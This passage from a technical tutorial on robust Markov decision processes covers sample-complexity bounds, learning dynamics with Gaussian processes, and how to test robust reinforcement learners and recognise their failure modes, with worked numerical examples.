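where f is unknown and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere. A kernel, chosen in advance, measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The function f has to belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space with a bounded norm, which limits how sharply f can change between similar pairs.

The learner fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction of f(s,a) and a standard deviation for every pair, including pairs it has never sampled. It then repeats three steps:

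1. Find the state-action pair with the largest standard deviation.
2. Query the simulator there once.
3. Update all predictions and standard deviations.

After N queries, the learner treats the predictions as the nominal dynamics, builds the uncertainty set around them and computes a robust policy. For a fixed kernel, the standard deviations depend on where the learner has sampled but not on what it observed, so it could plan all its queries in advance.

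The maximum information gain takes the place of the number of pairs in the bounds. It measures how much N observations can reveal about f:

G = the largest value of 1/2 × log det( I + K/v ) over all choices of N queries.

K is the table of similarities between the queried pairs, and v is the noise variance in the statistical model. With v = 1, G is 2.3 for 100 queries at nearly identical pairs and 35 for 100 queries at unrelated pairs. If all pairs are unrelated, G grows in proportion to S A, as in a table. For many common kernels, G grows more slowly than N, so the prediction error, which is of order √(G/N), shrinks to zero as N grows, even with infinitely many states.

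The next table gives the bounds of Ramesh and colleagues without their common factor, which is G times the square of the number of state variables, times a term that grows only logarithmically with N. For KL, lambda is a problem-dependent constant related to the penalty in the dual formula.

| Set | Number of queries | Radius factor at 0.01 | At 0.1 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | ((2 + sigma)/sigma)^2 / ((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2) | 40,000 | 440 | 25 |
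| Chi-square | ((1 + 2 sigma)/(√(1 + 2 sigma) - 1))^4 / ((1 - gamma)^8 epsilon^4) | 1.1 × 10^8 | 25,000 | 540 |
| KL | exp((2 - gamma)/((1 - gamma) lambda)) / (sigma^2 (1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2) | 10,000 | 100 | 4 |

All three bounds grow without limit as the radius shrinks, even though the problem approaches the ordinary non-robust one. For TV, at least, this growth seems to come from the proof. If a prediction is off by e and the noise has standard deviation s, the true and estimated next-state distributions are within TV distance e/(2s). The worst-case value then changes by at most e/(2s) times the span of V, at any radius. Adding up this error over the horizon gives the same rate without the radius factor, although the constant depends on s.

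The KL bound can be exponential in the effective horizon. With gamma = 0.99 and lambda = 5, the exponential factor is about 6 × 10^8. The KL bounds for finite tables that avoid such a factor depend on p-min, the smallest transition probability. Gaussian noise has no such minimum, so that approach does not apply directly.

With Gaussian noise, a KL radius of 0.1 allows the mean next state to shift by 0.45 standard deviations of the noise, and a TV radius of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.25. If the simulator places a robot's hand with random errors of about 1 millimetre, these sets include systematic shifts of less than half a millimetre. A modeller who expects larger shifts needs a much larger radius or a Wasserstein set. Wasserstein sets measure displacement directly, but these bounds do not cover them.

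Ramesh and colleagues tested the approach on three standard control problems. They computed the policy with robust fitted Q-iteration, which learns approximate robust Q-values from stored data. They generated these data from the learned model and compared the results with those of the same method trained on data from the simulator.

| Problem | Simulator queries with the learned model | Simulator queries without it |
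|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 60 | about 1 million |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 150 | 225 million |
| Moving a two-joint arm | 2,000 | 2 million |

The two versions performed similarly when the test environment changed, for example in the pendulum's length or the joints' stiffness. Under large changes, the version with the learned model generally did better than the non-robust methods.

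Computation limits the size of the problems this approach can handle. Fitting an exact Gaussian process requires solving a system with one equation for each pair of query and state variable, or 16,000 equations for the two-joint arm, and the solving time grows with the cube of the number of equations. The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the best robust policy for the learned model, but fitted Q-iteration only approximates it. The smoothness assumption can also fail, for example when a robot's foot hits the ground and its velocity changes abruptly. A smooth model can then be wrong near the impact even though its standard deviation there is small.

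## Testing a learner and recognising failure

The constants in the sample size theorems are too loose for working out how many samples a particular problem needs, and a program with a bug can still return a plausible policy. It is therefore worth testing a learner on a small problem with a known answer before trusting it on a large one.

### A test with a known answer

1. Choose a problem with known transition probabilities P0 that is small enough to solve exactly.
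2. Compute its best robust value by hand, or with code that shares nothing with the learner.
3. Run the learner on many independent datasets at each of several sample sizes, for example from N = 100 to N = 100,000 per state-action pair.
4. After each run, record the error in the learner's estimate of the best robust value. Then evaluate the returned policy over the uncertainty set around the true P0, and record how far it falls short of the optimum.
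5. Plot the average errors against N with both axes logarithmic, and fit a line. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√N, which gives a slope of -1/2.
6. Repeat the test at several radii, including zero.

For step 2, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Its program stores every probability, reward and radius as an exact fraction, so there is no rounding error. The test problems include grid navigation, stock control and machine replacement, with up to 256 states. Step 4 is what Grand-Clément calls the policy evaluation problem. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, a program can solve it by repeating the robust backup with the policy's own action instead of the best one.

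The factory machine from the earlier sections is a convenient test. With gamma = 0.9 and a total variation (TV) radius of 0.1, the best policy is to run the machine every day, which has a robust value of 2.70. Maintaining it every day has a robust value of 2.50. The next table shows what a correct plug-in learner should produce, according to a normal approximation.

| Samples per action | Average error in estimated robust value | Chance of choosing the wrong policy | Average loss of the chosen policy |
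|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 28% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 4% | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | Below one in a million | Practically 0 |

Only the error in the estimated value follows a line with slope -1/2. The policy is either right or loses 0.20, so its average loss falls slowly at first and then drops sharply. A tester who expects the policy's loss to follow a straight line would wrongly suspect a fault.

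An error curve that flattens out is a warning that part of the error does not depend on N. If the learner mistakes the TV radius of 0.1 for an L1 radius, its estimate converges to 3.08 and the error never falls below 0.37. Stopping value iteration too early or averaging many worst-case estimates from small batches has a similar effect. But if the reference solution uses the same faulty backup as the learner, both converge to 3.08 and the slope looks correct, which is why step 2 calls for separate code.

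In the radius sweep, the learner should agree with an ordinary solver at radius zero, and the exact robust value should never rise as the radius grows. The number of samples needed depends on how much the policies differ in value. For the machine, choosing the better policy 95 per cent of the time takes about 6,600 samples per action at a radius of 0.05, 840 at 0.1 and 160 at 0.2. If the permitted loss is 0.1, however, the learner needs no samples at a radius of 0.05, because even the worse policy loses only 0.098. A tester should therefore include a policy that picks actions at random, because if that policy also passes, the test can't distinguish a good learner from a useless one.

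### Published tests of the slope

Lu and colleagues tested their average-reward algorithm on a problem with three states. The process begins in a state without reward, stays there with probability p at each step, and otherwise moves to one of two rewarding states. In either rewarding state, one action earns 1 and stays put, and the other earns 5/6 and switches to the other rewarding state. They used three values of p, four distances, and both (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular uncertainty sets. For each combination they ran 30 trials at each of 20 sample sizes N between 10 and 100,000. The slopes, fitted from N = 1,000 upwards, ranged from -0.503 to -0.464.

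These slopes agree with the theory, but for KL and chi-square sets they reveal little about sampling error. Neither adversary can change a transition that is certain in the simulator, so the best robust average is exactly 1, and the learner's estimate is exact in both rewarding states. In the starting state, the estimate falls short by

(1 - gamma) / (1 - gamma × q),

where q is the worst-case probability of staying there. The algorithm sets gamma = 1 - 1/√N, so this error shrinks at about the rate 1/√N even for a learner that knows P0 perfectly. For p = 0.8 and a KL set, the formula alone gives a slope of about -0.47 over the fitted range, close to the shallowest slope in the experiment. To isolate the sampling error, a tester can compare the estimate with the exact discounted value for the same gamma.

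The larger problem has 20 states, 30 actions and randomly generated transition probabilities, so sampling error affects every state. With 20 trials at each of 30 sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, the slopes ranged from -0.527 to -0.490. Both experiments measured the error in the estimated average reward, not the loss of the learned policy, so they do not show whether policy learning needs the extra factor of 1/p-min in the theorem.

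Chen, Wang and Si also found slopes near -1/2, with a single run for each data point. On a two-state problem, they compared their algorithms with an earlier robust Q-learning method. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 100,000, the error of their reduction to a discounted problem fell from 0.054 to 0.0012, while the error of Q-learning fell only from 0.075 to 0.026. Q-learning's slope of about -0.15 shows how a slow learner looks in such a plot. They also tried a problem with 20 states and 30 actions at a KL radius of 0.4, which is larger than their theorem allows. The slope stayed near -1/2, so a good slope does not prove that a theorem's conditions hold.

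Li, Wang and Si used a stock-control problem to test the case of discounted reward and s-rectangular sets. The stock ranges from a backlog of 5 to a surplus of 10, the shop orders up to 5 items, and daily demand is 0 to 4 items with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. With gamma = 0.9 and a radius of 1/6, the error in the estimated value fell with a slope of about -0.5 for both KL and chi-square.

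They also tested how the error depends on problem size, using a construction from the proofs of lower bounds. Every action in every starting state leads to its own rewarding state, which the process eventually leaves for good. They fixed the number of actions at 65 and varied the number of states from 10 to 1,000, then fixed the number of states and varied the number of actions. With a constant number of samples per state-action pair, the error divided by log(SA) did not increase, which is consistent with a total sample size proportional to SA. But this is a weak test, because a larger problem of this kind is just more independent copies of the same small problem, and the largest of many independent errors grows very slowly with their number. A problem in which every state can lead to many others would be more likely to reveal an additional factor of S.

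### Counting successful runs

Because a policy's loss does not follow a straight line, Yang, Chen and Chi measured N95, the number of samples per state-action pair at which 95 per cent of runs return an epsilon-optimal robust policy. They ran at least 1,000 trials at each sample size, and 2,000 at sizes near N95. They then fitted a non-decreasing curve to the success rates and took N95 as the point where it reaches 95 per cent.

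One set of test problems is designed to isolate each part of an average-reward rate for TV sets, which depends on the ordinary span H0, the robust span H-sigma and the radius. One problem has three actions with average rewards of 0.024, 0.023 and 0.021 in the simulator. The first action reaches its rewarding state with probability only 0.0003 per step, so an adversary with a radius of 0.002 can block it completely. The second action has no uncertainty and is the best robust choice.

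| What they varied | Range | What they held fixed | Growth of N95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0, where the ordinary policy is robust enough | 8 to 80 | epsilon = 0.02, sigma = 0.000025 | Linear |
| H-sigma, where sigma × H-sigma^2 is small | 8 to 40 | epsilon = 0.001, H0 = 80 | Linear |
| Sigma, where sigma × H-sigma^2 dominates | 0.02 to 0.22 | H-sigma = 50 | Linear |
| H-sigma, where sigma × H-sigma^2 dominates | 40 to 140 | sigma = 0.1 | Quadratic |

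All four results match the theory. Epsilon stayed fixed within each experiment, so the tests do not separately check the factor 1/epsilon^2.

In another experiment, Yang, Chen and Chi tested the algorithm that chooses between ordinary and robust policies without knowing the spans. They varied sigma × H0/epsilon from 0.2 to 2 in 15 steps, for nine values of H0. The algorithm chose ordinary policies at 0.2 and robust ones at 2. It switched at similar ratios for all values of H0, which supports using this ratio to decide whether an ordinary policy is good enough. At both ends of the range, the algorithm selected an effective horizon within a factor of two of the one the theory recommends.

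All 26,100 runs returned an epsilon-optimal policy, but each run had ten times as many samples as the formula gives without its constants, so this success rate does not show how the algorithm behaves when data are scarce. A separate comparison addressed this with 270,000 paired trials, in which not knowing the spans raised N95 by at most a constant factor.

### Signs of failure

**A rare next state is missing from the data.** An outcome with probability 0.1 fails to appear in 20 draws about 12 per cent of the time, since 0.9^20 = 0.12. Every distribution in a KL or chi-square set around the estimate then gives that outcome zero probability, whatever the radius. Suppose the missing outcome is the failure of the maintained machine, with gamma = 0.9 and a KL radius of 0.1. The learner estimates the value of maintenance as 7.0 instead of 2.1 and usually chooses it, although running the machine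 is slightly better. A TV set of the same radius gives a smaller error, with an estimate of 3.7 instead of 2.5.

If 1,000 state-action pairs each have an outcome with a probability of 10 per cent, 20 samples per pair will miss that outcome at about 120 of them. Seeing all 1,000 outcomes with 95 per cent probability requires 94 samples per pair. The theorems avoid this problem by requiring a minimum sample size. For the stock-control problem of Li, Wang and Si, that minimum is about 1,400 samples per pair at 95 per cent confidence.

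In repeated runs, missed next states typically show up as a few estimates far above the rest, or as a sudden drop in the estimated value when a new next state appears. With only one dataset, the learner can count the next states that appear exactly once for each state-action pair. The sum of these counts divided by the total number of samples is the Good-Turing estimate of the probability of next states not yet seen, averaged over the pairs.

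**The radius is so large that all actions look alike.** The Q-values of the actions in a state then differ only by the immediate rewards. Even a random policy may have almost no loss, as in the earlier two-room example at a TV radius of 0.1 or more, so a low loss isn't evidence that the learner works.

In average-reward problems, too large a radius can also make the answer depend on the starting state, as Chen, Wang and Si note for their two-state problem. A tester can suspect this if the rescaled values (1 - gamma) × V still differ between states as gamma approaches 1.

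**The deployed system makes transitions that the uncertainty set excludes.** With KL and chi-square sets, this can happen at any radius. If the real system makes even one transition that has zero probability in the simulator, no KL or chi-square set around P0 contains the real system. If the robust value doesn't change as the radius grows, the modeller should check which transitions the adversary can use.

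**Gamma is too close to 1 for the data.** Suppose a machine earns 1 a day and fails with probability 0.001, and the TV radius is 0.001. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of the machine's estimated robust value is 2.6 per cent of the value at gamma = 0.99 and 10.5 per cent at gamma = 0.999. A learner can check for this problem by splitting the samples in half and solving for a policy on each half. If the halves agree at a lower gamma but give very different values or policies at a higher one, the higher gamma needs more data. In the algorithm of Yang, Chen and Chi, the sample size limits how close to 1 the candidate discount factors can be.

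The reported robust value comes only from the estimated set, and it tends to be too high because the plug-in method has an upward bias. For the machine in the table above, with 100 samples per action, the reported value averages about 2.8, but the true robust value of the learned policy averages 2.64. If the reported value keeps falling as N grows, this bias is a likely cause.

In a test with known P0, evaluating the policy over the true uncertainty set avoids the problem. When P0 is unknown, the learner can evaluate the finished policy on fresh simulator samples. This removes the bias from choosing the policy that looked best, but not the smaller bias in the estimated worst case. The learner should therefore subtract a margin for sampling error, as Yang, Chen and Chi do when they compare candidate policies.

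### What the tests leave untested

In all of these experiments, the uncertainty set surrounds the simulator that supplied the samples, so they can show that a learner solves its robust problem, but not that the set contains a real system. The test problems are also small. Apart from the one made of independent copies, the largest has 600 state-action pairs.

Some experiments in earlier sections changed the environment, for example by altering a coin's bias or a pendulum's length. But the experimenters chose those changes, and a real system can differ from its simulator in ways that nobody thought to vary. A more demanding test would use a second, more detailed simulator in place of the real system and keep it hidden from whoever chooses the distance and radius.

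The tester can compare the policy's return in the hidden environment with its robust value. If the return is lower by more than sampling error, the environment lies outside the uncertainty set. A higher return does not prove that the environment lies inside the set, because the policy may have avoided the states where the simulator is least accurate.
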